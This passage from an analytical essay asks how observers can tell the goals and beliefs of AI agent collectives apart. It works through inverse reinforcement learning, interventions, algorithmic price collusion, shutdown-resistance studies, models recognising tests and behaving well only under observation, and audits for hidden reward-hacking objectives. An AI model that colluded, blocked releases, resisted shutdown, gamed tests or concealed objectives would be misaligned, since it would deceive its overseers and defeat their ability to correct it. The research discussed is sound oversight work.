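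Shum and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly. There are 5 ways to divide three agents into teams, counting the case where each works alone. There are 203 ways to divide six agents and 115,975 ways to divide ten, and these counts don't include the different ways each team might plan.

In a newer experiment, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat two people as a single "we-agent" that weighs rewards against costs. Besides physical effort, they include a cost for discomfort, which depends on the riskiness of an action and the intimacy *I* of the relationship, on a scale from 0 to 1:

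$$\text{discomfort}=\text{risk}\times(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent *γ* determines how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows. Suppose two people bite from the same burrito, which has a risk of 4, and let *γ* be 1. For close friends with an intimacy of 0.9, the discomfort is 0.4. For new colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, it is 3.6. If fetching a knife takes 2 units of effort, the friends will share bites and the colleagues will fetch the knife, so sharing bites is a sign of friendship. But if the only knife is in another building and fetching it takes 5 units, the colleagues will share bites too, so sharing reveals much less about the relationship.

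Desire, circumstances and the relationship are therefore competing explanations of what a pair does. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, Chen and colleagues found that their model captured how people inferred each of the three from short stories. So a profile of a group of AI agents has to include how its members relate to one another, which gives an interpreter one more thing to adjust when the evidence doesn't fit. She can't use the model to determine whether a pair forms an agent, because the model assumes that it does.

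### Whether group profiles are idle

A critic could accept all these examples and conclude that we should stop using group profiles. We can tell whether the change will ship from how each reviewer voted and how the company counts the votes, and we can work out the traffic from what each driver wants. A group's beliefs and goals would then explain nothing further, so there would be no real question about which rival profile is correct.

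The critic is right that some groups have no shared goal, so this should be one of the candidate explanations. In the duel, each agent's own values and confidence fully explain its choice, so there is no need to ascribe a goal to the pair. The same is true of the drivers if the selfish profile is correct. Roelofs's criterion gives the same result. Several people jointly desire something only if each of them desires it and they are disposed to act on it together, which requires them to know of one another's desires, be able to coordinate, and be willing to bear their own share of the burden. Selfish drivers may all wish that average times were lower, but none will take the slower road to lower them, so they do not jointly desire it.

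Explanations in terms of members need not replace explanations in terms of the group. Under the premise-based procedure with two premises, 16 of the 64 combinations of votes lead the company to deploy. Someone who knows the actual votes can explain one deployment, but someone who knows that the group deploys whatever it believes to be safe and requested can explain all 16. That person can also predict what the company will do with a change when only the group's official findings are available. The group profile also remains useful if the company replaces the reviewers but keeps the procedure.

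The critic's argument would also rule out explaining a single reviewer's vote by its beliefs. The vote can be explained by the calculations in the reviewer's neural network, but we don't usually conclude that the reviewer's beliefs explain nothing. The critic can fairly reply that we have already found it useful to ascribe beliefs and goals to the reviewer, while the usefulness of ascribing them to the group is still in dispute. The comparison shows only that a lower-level explanation doesn't automatically make a higher-level one redundant, so each group profile still has to be justified by what it lets us predict.

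Ascribing profiles to individual members instead of the group doesn't remove the rivalry either. If each of the six release agents has two profiles that fit its behaviour, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations for the team, unless evidence about one agent also rules out profiles for another. In large groups, tracking every member may not be feasible, and Shum and colleagues suggest that an observer may have to use coarser methods that ignore individual mental states.

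A group profile is most useful when it predicts that a pattern will outlast the members who produce it. Suppose the managers remove the agent that keeps asking for more security reviews, and another agent, which had never asked for one, starts to do so. The blocking profile and the false-alarm profile both predict this, but an explanation based only on the removed agent's habits does not. This evidence still isn't conclusive, because if all six agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, each may have had the tendency all along, and a single profile of that model would predict the replacement's behaviour just as well.

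## What interventions can settle

Replacing one of the release agents was an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor to see how behaviour responds. It did not distinguish the blocking profile from the false-alarm profile, but the managers can try other interventions, such as proving to the agents that the new version leaves the records intact.

Observation supports weaker conclusions than intervention. Suppose the team delays more in weeks when a test machine reports damaged records. The reports may cause the delays, but a heavy workload could both slow the agents and produce faulty reports. If the managers switch the reports on and off at random, workload can no longer explain why delays differ with and without them.

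It is even harder to find out what would have happened on one particular occasion. Suppose the managers start 100 copies of the team and show the proof to 50 of them, and 25 teams in each half ship the program. The proof may have made no difference to any team. Or half of all the teams may ship only if they see the proof, while the others take it as a sign that something is wrong and ship only if they don't see it. Both explanations fit the result, but a team that saw the proof and shipped would have shipped anyway under the first explanation and not under the second.

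A counterfactual test checks what the collective would have done had one factor been different. Such tests are easier to run on software than on people because engineers can save the state of all six agents just before a decision and run them twice from that point, once with the proof and once without it. If everything else stays the same, including the random numbers the models use to choose their words, comparing the two runs comes close to showing whether the proof changed the decision. The runs may still differ by chance if the agents call outside services, so the engineers would have to repeat the comparison.

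### Replacing a belief with a known chance

An intervention can separate the two profiles of the server agent, which no choice between purchases could do. On Profile A it counts money earned in an outage nine times over, and on Profile B it overestimates the chance of an outage. Suppose the managers take control of the outages for a few months. Each Monday a random number generator causes an outage with a chance of one in five, nothing else can cause one, and the agent knows this. The scores become:

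$$A:\;0.2\times 9x+0.8y=1.8x+0.8y\qquad\qquad B:\;0.2x+0.8y$$

On A, the backup server scores 16.8 and advertising 9.0, so the agent buys the server. On B, the server scores 4.0 and advertising 7.4, so it buys advertising.

The monitor's warning couldn't do this because it only adjusted the probability each profile started with. The generator replaces those probabilities with a single number, the same for every profile. If the agent buys the server, an interpreter can keep Profile B only by adding that the agent doesn't believe the managers' announcement. She would be inventing this distrust to save the profile, and if she has to do it again next month, Dennett's point about strings of excuses applies.

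### Recovering goals from several environments

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out how much an observer can learn by changing an agent's surroundings. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed observing the agent in several environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea for a machine that learns what a human wants, but the mathematics is the same when people study a machine. They allow the observer to add known rewards to the subject's hidden ones. Two hidden reward functions then lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same amount in every state.

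An observer who can design the tasks can find the hidden rewards by binary search. Suppose an agent values keeping a release on hold at somewhere between −1 and 1, and can always move to a neutral state worth 0.

1. The managers add nothing, and the agent keeps the release on hold. The hidden value is at least 0.
2. They charge 0.5 for staying on hold, and the agent leaves. The value is at most 0.5.
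3. They charge 0.25, and the agent stays. The value is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven choices locate the value to within 0.01. The same seven tasks can locate the values for every state at once. But the method requires the agent to act optimally and to weigh the managers' charge alongside its own goals at a known rate.

There is no such guarantee when tasks arise in the course of work, because an agent that faces the same task every day reveals nothing new. For this case, Amin and colleagues prove that an observer who predicts the subject's behaviour and learns from each serious error will make a number of such errors at most proportional to *d*² log(*d*/*ε*), where *d* is the number of features that matter to the subject and *ε* is the loss that counts as serious. The managers could therefore become good at predicting the agents without ever identifying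 their goals. That may be enough for routine work, though one of the remaining errors could cause a large loss.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, provided these differ enough. For example, the agent that ships programs behaved the same whether it got 10 points for shipping or 3.6 for passing the tests and 6 for shipping, because with a discount factor of 0.9 a draft was worth 9 either way. Now suppose another job would give the agent 6 points immediately. The agent will still choose the program under either reward. But if the discount factor falls to 0.5, the first reward makes the program worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the agent takes the other job. The second makes it worth 3.6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.6, and the agent stays with the program. The managers could lower the discount factor by making the company likely to cancel the program between steps, since an uncertain future reward counts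 for less.

Cao and colleagues' theorem covers an agent that chooses better actions more often, with a known degree of consistency. Suppose it has 5 states and 4 actions, so there are 20 unknown rewards. Its behaviour supplies only 15 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1. That leaves five unknowns, one for each state. Observing the agent in a second environment gives 20 equations for 10 unknowns, which are the values of each state in each environment. Unless the environments are too alike, these equations either fix the rewards up to a constant or have no solution. If they have no solution, the agent isn't pursuing one fixed reward in the way the method assumes. They add that when the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in measuring the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

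Applying the theorem to a collective is risky because the theorem requires the reward to stay the same in both environments, and a new environment can change which members have influence. If the managers move most of the testing from one agent to another, the team's behaviour may start to reflect the second agent's goals, and an observer would then be comparing two differently run groups.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. If Profile B is true of the server agent, an observer who assumes that the agent knows the real outage rate will report Profile A, even though her calculation is correct.

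### Recovering beliefs from choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assume that the observer already knows the agent's goal and ask what the observer can infer from its choices about how it represents the world. They measure the agent's performance by regret, the amount by which its policy's expected utility falls short of the best policy's. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model, which represents what influences what and how strongly. An observer can reconstruct that model from the agent's choices.

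The reconstruction relies on finding the point at which a choice changes. Suppose it is known that the server agent values all money equally. The managers announce that they will force an outage with probability *m* and otherwise leave the matter to chance. The backup server is better than advertising once the overall probability of an outage exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46. If the agent switches to the server when *m* reaches 0.40, then its own estimate *p* of the ordinary chance of an outage must satisfy:

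$$0.40+0.60\,p\approx 0.46$$

So *p* is about 0.1. By mixing changes to different variables, an observer can also recover how variables the agent never mentions depend on one another. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed model grow roughly in proportion to its regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments and found that its accuracy declined in this way as they allowed more regret.

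The theorem applies only if the agent knows about each change and does well under changes to every variable in the environment. The agent's decisions also must not influence the environment, which rules out most of what the release agents do, although Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases. For the release team, the need to know the goal is a bigger obstacle. By the managers' standards, a team that delays a launch for three weeks has high regret, so the theorem implies nothing about its beliefs. To apply the theorem, an engineer would have to assume a goal by which the delay was a success, such as blocking the release, but the engineers disagree about what the team's goal is.

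With these theorems, an observer who knows either an agent's beliefs or its goals can find the other. People who watch an AI collective usually know neither. A device like the random number generator helps by making one belief common knowledge, but the managers would need a separate device for every disputed belief, and they can't let chance determine whether a program corrupts records.

### How far predictions carry to new settings

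Observers can rarely try every change, so they must extrapolate from the few settings they have seen. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how little observers may be able to infer this way. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and correctly predicts what each does for its current patients. These patients fall into five equally common types, two of which have good blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure.

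The AI might be using either of two models of the disease, both of which give the right result for every type of patient it has treated so far. Under the first model, among patients on the new drug, treatment 0 would help one type in five and treatment 1 would help four in five. Under the second, treatment 0 would help four in five and treatment 1 two in five. The AI will therefore choose treatment 1 if it uses the first model and treatment 0 if it uses the second. Nobody can tell from its record which treatment it will choose, because none of the three types that normally have poor blood pressure has ever been seen with good blood pressure.

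Sometimes an observer can still rule out a choice. In this example, she adds the share of present patients who have good blood pressure and do well on treatment 1 to the share who have good blood pressure and do badly on treatment 0. If the total is above 1, the AI must prefer treatment 1 in the new setting. Here the total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so she can't rule out treatment 0. The total can exceed 1 only if more than half the present patients already have good blood pressure. These predictions therefore work best when the conditions of the new setting are already common in the old one. Observing the AI in more environments makes the predictions tighter.

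They fail completely in two situations that matter for AI collectives. If the agent knows that its environment has changed but nobody has specified how, no behaviour in the old environment excludes any choice in the new one. The same is true if the goal the agent pursues could be unrelated to the one the observer has been measuring. Knowing that the two goals usually go together allows some inference, but in the medical example even a 90% match excludes neither treatment.

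Behaviour also cannot establish whether an AI believes it treats people fairly, but for a different reason. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if the outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is compatible with an agent that believes all its decisions are fair in this sense, and with one that believes some are very unfair. The definition compares the same person's outcomes in two different groups, but the data contain only one of these outcomes for each person.

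Two of the people who proved that a causal model can be recovered from choices also proved these limits. The results are consistent because recovery requires choices under an enormous range of changes, while the limits apply to observers who have seen only a few. The managers can therefore learn a lot from ten passed tests about similar situations, but they may learn nothing about a new kind of situation.

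### Why the theorems assume a competent planner

All these results depend on the agent being good at getting what it wants. Amin and colleagues assume optimal behaviour, Cao and colleagues assume a known pattern of near-optimal behaviour, and Richens and Everitt assume low regret. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes what it takes to be expected utility, though they also give weaker results for an agent that does so approximately.

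All of them need some such assumption. Moving Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent to a new environment doesn't expose it, because its two reversals cancel there too. In the binary search, it would stay on hold and leave at the same charges as the agent with the intended goal. More experiments would produce more behaviour to explain, but all of it would fit both agents.

In practice, an observer may mistake a collective's incompetence for a different goal. Suppose the release agents know the records are safe and want to ship, but can't agree on who should press the button. Proof of safety won't end the delay, and an observer who assumes competence will take the continued delay as support for the blocking profile. The managers can guard against this error by giving the same team a job where its goal isn't in doubt, such as releasing a harmless demonstration program. If that also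 takes three weeks, poor coordination becomes the better explanation. The check isn't conclusive, because a team might coordinate well on an easy release and badly on a hard one.

### Whether the collective would act differently

Before asking what a collective wants, we can ask whether its behaviour is directed at anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A system passes the test if it would act differently had its actions different effects. A company that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

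Their main example is a mouse on ice, between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, a mouse that knows this should head left. It should also head left if somebody moves the cheese there and the ice stays as it was.

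The test can also separate what an agent values for itself from what it uses as a means. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The managers could test the same way whether the release agents want undamaged records or only a clean log. They would arrange for the log to stay clean whatever happens, tell the agents this, and then vary how much damage an early release would do. Agents that care about the records will still wait longer when the damage would be greater, while agents that care only about the log will not.

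The agents have to know about the intervention, because they can adapt only to changes they have been told about or have experienced. If the managers change something secretly, the agents will carry on with a policy they chose for the old situation, and the experiment will reveal only their habits. Kenton and colleagues point out that some systems never adapt on their own. If a thermostat is connected to a machine that cools the room instead of heating it, it will keep switching the machine on and off at the wrong times. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a group of programs with fixed habits could behave as an agent only because somebody keeps replacing the ones that perform badly.

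The managers can apply the test to a collective at two levels, the group's goal and the members' own payoffs. Suppose each release agent earns a fee for every fault it finds. The managers could first hand the launch to another team, so that nothing the six agents do affects its date. A group that aimed to block the launch would then have no reason to keep looking for faults, but agents that want fees would carry on. If the managers then abolish the fees and the fault-finding stops, the members were pursuing their own payoffs. The same test distinguishes selfish drivers from cooperative ones in Braess's network, since only cooperative drivers respond to a change that affects the average trip but not their own options.

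The test doesn't always determine how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a common design for learning programs, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each will bring. The test identifies two agents with different goals, because the actor tries to get a high estimate and the critic tries to make accurate ones. A coarser description treats the pair as one agent that tries to get reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. In another example, a human and a robot pursue exactly the same goal, and the test wrongly merges them into one agent. It would also merge six release agents that all wanted to block the launch. The managers would then know that the goal existed, but not whether removing one agent could get rid of it.

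*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result can depend on how a researcher models the system. The procedure requires separate variables for the rules that govern a system, such as how slippery the ice is. The same system can be modelled with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a variable can also change which of the others look like goals. These problems weaken the test more as a definition of agency than as a way of comparing profiles, because two engineers can agree on the variables beforehand and then see which profile predicts the result.

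### Forcing a price cut

Economists used an intervention of this kind on pricing programs before language models were in wide use. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made.

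The high prices alone didn't show why the programs charged them. Each program might have learned to punish a rival that undercut it, or the programs might never have discovered that undercutting was profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the following periods. Programs that had failed to discover undercutting would have had no reason to respond like this.

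The result reveals a strategy, but it doesn't require a shared goal. Suppose a seller earns 10 a week at the high price. If it undercuts its rival, it earns 15 that week, then 4 a week during a three-week price war. Over the four weeks, undercutting earns 15 + 3 × 4 = 27 and keeping the price high earns 40, so a seller that cares only about its own profit will keep the price high. Both sellers can therefore be selfish and still charge customers what a cartel would.

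Later work suggests that each system needs its own test. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) studied learning programs that bought and stored energy, and concluded that apparent collusion can result from programs not exploring their options enough. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had agents based on language models set prices, and these also settled above the competitive level, much faster than the older programs. Changing a few innocuous-looking phrases in the agents' instructions considerably changed how far above that level their prices settled. Further analysis indicated that a wish to avoid price wars contributed to the high prices. Neither version of the instructions called for collusion, so an observer who knew only the prices might have ascribed a much worse aim to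 the people who wrote the instructions.

### Coordination beyond the parts

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether groups of language models coordinate in ways that their members' individual behavior doesn't explain. In each round of a game, every agent proposes a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps jumping from one side of the target to the other, so they need to take on different roles.

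One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's state predicts its next state with how well the members do so separately:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here *V* is the group's error, *X_k* is agent *k*'s contribution, and *I* is the information, in bits, that one quantity provides about another. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1, and whether their picks match this round determines whether they match in the next. Neither pick alone helps predict whether the next picks will match, but the two together determine it, so *S* is 1 bit. If ten agents instead always make the same choice, and each one's choice perfectly predicts the group's next state, the group provides 1 bit and the members provide 10 in total, so *S* is −9 even though their coordination is perfect. Riedl therefore also used other measures and compared each with its value in shuffled data, for example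 after shifting the agents' records in time relative to one another.

Preliminary trials with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 covered 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. The main experiments used groups of ten and randomly varied their instructions. Some groups received only the rules. In others, each agent also got a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In a third set, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

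All three kinds of group showed signs of coordination over time. Groups given only the rules showed little alignment between members. Personas produced stable differences between members, but only the instruction to think about others produced complementary differences that served the goal. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that, in Riedl's data, neither the information that members shared nor the information available only from members taken together predicted success by itself, but the combination of the two did.

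Because Riedl assigned the instructions at random, the experiment shows that they caused the differences. The results also give reason not to infer goals from such measures. Every agent in every group had the same task, so the groups that coordinated poorly had a common goal but lacked a way of dividing the work. The groups with only the rules still scored high on some measures of joint behaviour, so a high score on those doesn't show that a group is pursuing anything together.

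### Clearer instructions in shutdown tests

A dispute in 2025 concerned whether a single intervention had distinguished a goal from a misunderstanding. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), it reported that several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown and finished the task. Some commentators took this as evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

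In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind proposed that the models interfered with shutdown because they were confused by their instructions. The models had been told both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers repeated the test and stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the models they tested stopped interfering. Confusion about priorities would explain this result, but a strong desire to keep running should have led to at least some interference even then.

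However, the clarification both corrected a belief and gave the models a new, more forceful order, which a model with a weak preference for staying on might obey. Palisade Research then tested more models and wordings, and found that some models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to. How often they did so depended on the wording and on where the instruction appeared. The results are strong evidence against a robust drive for self-preservation in the models that complied. They don't support one explanation for every model, and even the remaining interference could come from an excessive drive to finish tasks.

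### Four interventions on a collective

The release team's managers could try four interventions. The table gives the most likely result of each if the agents share the goal of blocking the release, if they share the false belief that the release would damage records, and if they share no goal and each just follows its own checklist.

| Intervention | Shared bad goal | Shared false belief | No shared goal |
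|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a belief: prove that the records are safe | The delay continues, perhaps with a new pretext | The delay ends once the proof reaches the agents that act on the belief | Little changes, because the checklists stay the same |
| Change a payoff: stop rewarding agents for finding faults | The delay continues by other means | The delay continues, because the records still seem at risk | The delay shrinks as each agent adjusts |
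| Cut communication: close the message board | The delay continues but becomes less organized | The delay fades if the belief was stored only on the board | Little changes, except where one agent's work depends on another's |
| Replace members: bring in different models | The delay ends if the goal was in the old members, but not if it comes from shared instructions | The delay continues if the newcomers accept the old warning | The delay changes with the habits of whoever was replaced |

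No row decides the matter alone. If the delay survives the proof, a shared false belief becomes unlikely, but a bad goal and a set of separate checklists with no shared goal remain possible. Removing the reward for finding faults then helps distinguish them. For example, suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and the managers judge that the delay would survive the proof with probability 0.9 under a bad goal, 0.2 under a false belief and 0.8 with no shared goal. If it does survive, the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.11 and 0.42. If the managers judge that the delay would survive removing the reward with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, in the same order, and it survives that too, the probability of a bad goal rises to about 0.72. Other judgments would give a different figure, but the calculation shows why two tests with different weaknesses are more informative than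 the same test run twice.

These predictions depend on where the goal or belief is located. Closing the message board won't remove a false belief that each agent has copied into its own notes. Replacing five agents won't help if the sixth tells the newcomers about the old warning. The managers should write down their predictions for this team before they intervene, because afterwards they could easily explain almost any result by saying the belief was located somewhere else.

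An intervention can also change more than intended. Cutting communication may stop agents from sharing a false alarm, but it also makes legitimate work harder, and a longer delay might reflect only that difficulty. To check, the managers could close a different channel that carries nothing about the release and compare the results.

### Collectives that recognize a test

All four predictions assume that the agents treat the intervention as a normal part of their work. A collective that wants to block the release might recognize a test and cooperate until it is over. This behavior is consistent with one constant goal, together with the belief that being caught would make that goal harder to achieve.

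Language models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model was well above chance at telling them apart, though not as good as the human comparison group. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, intervened on models' belief that they were being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested, and more when they were less aware. At least for those models, good behaviour in a test is therefore partly a response to being tested.

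A group may be more likely to recognize a test than any one of its members. If each of six agents has an independent 10% chance of recognizing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, and that agent can alert the others. Copies of one model would often notice the same clues, so the real figure could be lower. The managers could stop the warning from spreading by cutting communication before the test, but doing so may reveal the test.

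Passing a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour the more often a bad collective would recognize the test. Suppose a well-behaved collective always passes, and a bad one passes only the 80% of tests it recognizes. One pass then multiplies the odds that a collective is well-behaved by only 1/0.8 = 1.25. Ten passes would multiply the odds by about 9 if a bad collective recognized each test independently. But if it would recognize all ten by the same feature, such as an unrealistic company name, the nine passes after the first add no evidence.

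Managers can make detection harder by placing small interventions in real work. They can also run so many that real work often looks like a test. Suppose a bad collective would gain 1 by blocking a release undetected and lose 9 if caught. It will attempt this only if:

$$(1-t)\times 1>t\times 9$$

where *t* is the probability it gives to being in a test. The condition fails once *t* reaches 0.1, so if the agents think at least one release in ten might be a test, even a collective with the blocking goal will ship on time. This protects the company for as long as the threat remains credible, but it makes the agents' goal harder to discover. A collective that wants to ship and one that is afraid of being caught will now behave the same way in tests and in real work, so each launch that goes smoothly tells the managers less about what the agents would do if the tests stopped.

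## What internal records can settle

If the agents behave well because any launch might be a test, watching more launches won't help the managers much. But the managers own the machines, so they can read the agents' messages, their shared files and the reasoning they write before acting. With some models, they can also record the activity inside the neural network. Whether these records can separate profiles that fit the same behaviour depends partly on whether facts inside a group help determine what the group believes and wants. Functionalists think they do, and interpretivists about groups mostly deny it.

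### Two committees with the same members

Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, imagines a philosophy department that fills its committees by drawing names from an urn. The teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five members. A university rule lets either committee dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that a coin toss will settle what the committees intend. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other. It lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist.

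Strohmaier uses the case to argue against interpretivism:

1. Groups with the same members can still be different groups. The teaching committee has duties that the public engagement committee lacks.
2. Interpretivists hold that a group's intentions depend only on its outward behaviour and on how it is disposed to behave. Talk among the members doesn't count, just as the firing of neurons doesn't count as a person's behaviour.
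3. Whenever these five people deal with anyone outside, both committees do so. Their outward behaviour is therefore the same.
4. Their dispositions don't reveal the difference either. Before the toss, nobody could have said how the coin would land, and afterwards neither committee exists to answer questions.
5. Even so, each committee intended to end itself and not the other. The members saw the coin land, and they all give the same account of the meeting.
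6. The committees' intentions therefore depend on something that interpretivism leaves out.

Strohmaier concludes that functionalism is the better theory of group agency because it can take account of what happened at the meeting. He tentatively suggests that an intention belongs to a group if it has the right causal connection to the group's representation of itself. The members thought of one decision as the teaching committee's and the other as the public engagement committee's, so on this view each intention belongs to the committee they had in mind.

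An interpretivist could answer by disputing the boundary between behaviour and mechanism in the second step. Strohmaier had to draw this boundary himself, because List, Pettit and Tollefsen never gave an explicit one. He counts a member's act as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. An interpretivist could instead count the announcement at the meeting as something the committees did. A weaker answer is that it is indeterminate which committee ended which, which is hard to accept when the coin landed heads and the members had agreed what heads would mean.

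Strohmaier objects that interpretivism would then hardly differ from functionalism. But some difference would remain, since an interpretivist could consider what members say to one another and still ignore what goes on in their heads. Tollefsen would find this answer harder to give, since, as Strohmaier points out, her view is interesting partly because it lets us ascribe an intention to the Ford Motor Company without considering what its president discussed with colleagues.

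Two AI collectives can easily have the same members. Suppose the same six agents serve as a company's release team and its incident team, and they delete an old log. The deletion doesn't show which team decided on it, but the agents' messages might. O'Madagain's *Can Groups have Concepts?* explains how to distinguish a hiring committee from a Christmas party committee with the same members. Its conditions for a group's belief or desire are close to Bratman's conditions for a shared intention, but they also require the members' intentions to refer to the group in question. The members' reasons for hiring someone refer to the hiring committee, so the hire is attributed to that committee rather than the party committee.

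These conditions also distinguish a dance troupe from a crowd that makes the same movements while running for shelter from the rain. To apply them to the six agents, the engineers need to check which team the agents' plans refer to.

### From a network's states to beliefs and goals

Engineers can also look inside a collective's members. Lewis's interpreter had to work out Karl's attitudes from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers proposes a similar project for AI that starts from computational facts. These include a network's structure, its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. Engineers can know nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, whereas nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl.

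Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, which would list a system's important attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, then a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Current methods mostly detect concepts, which aren't enough to identify a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition isn't enough. Suppose engineers find that the coordinating agent represents the proposition that the release is blocked. The agent might want the release blocked, believe that it is blocked, or be supposing that it is blocked to work out what would follow.

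Researchers try to find out what a state represents by studying its causes and effects. They studied both in an experiment with the board game Othello. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that learned the game only from lists of moves. Researchers trained probes, small programs that predict a fact from a network's activations, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Chalmers adds that when researchers altered the activations as if a black tile were white, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. The activations tracked the board and guided the model's play, which is roughly what a belief does.

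Goals are harder to find with probes. The researchers could train their probes because they knew where the tiles were, but nobody has a list of an AI's true goals. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list. It breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When researchers amplified one feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so this feature might reflect a habit instead of a goal.

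Internal evidence could still show whether the server agent counts money earned in an outage nine times over, as on Profile A, or overestimates the chance of an outage, as on Profile B. Suppose engineers find a state that tracks how likely the agent has reason to think various events are, and that it stands at 0.1 for an outage. They raise it to 0.5. If A is correct, the agent now scores purchases as follows:

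$$0.5\times 9x+0.5y=4.5x+0.5y$$

The agent's choices should therefore give money earned in an outage nine times the weight of other money, where before they gave both equal weight. If the agent's purchases change in this way, a functionalist has good reason to accept Profile A.

But the agent may have no such state. Training might produce a network that adds earnings in an outage to earnings otherwise, without representing a probability or a value. The engineers could then know every number in the network and find nothing that makes A or B correct. A functionalist would have to say that the choice between A and B is indeterminate, or that the agent has neither profile. The random number generator wouldn't settle it either, because the agent would have no estimate that the announced odds could replace.

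Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they argue that representations alone don't amount to beliefs and desires. Nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence for those inconclusive. The engineers therefore still need behavioural tests, even if they can read the network.

### Auditing models with a known answer

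Researchers can check how well auditors use such evidence by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

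Human auditors are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat the game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations. The other half learned it from invented documents that described it, a technique inspired by Marks and colleagues. All 56 then received further training not to confess.

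The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. When it could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue, and didn't look inside the network.

Tools that examined the models' internals were less useful. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse when using them.

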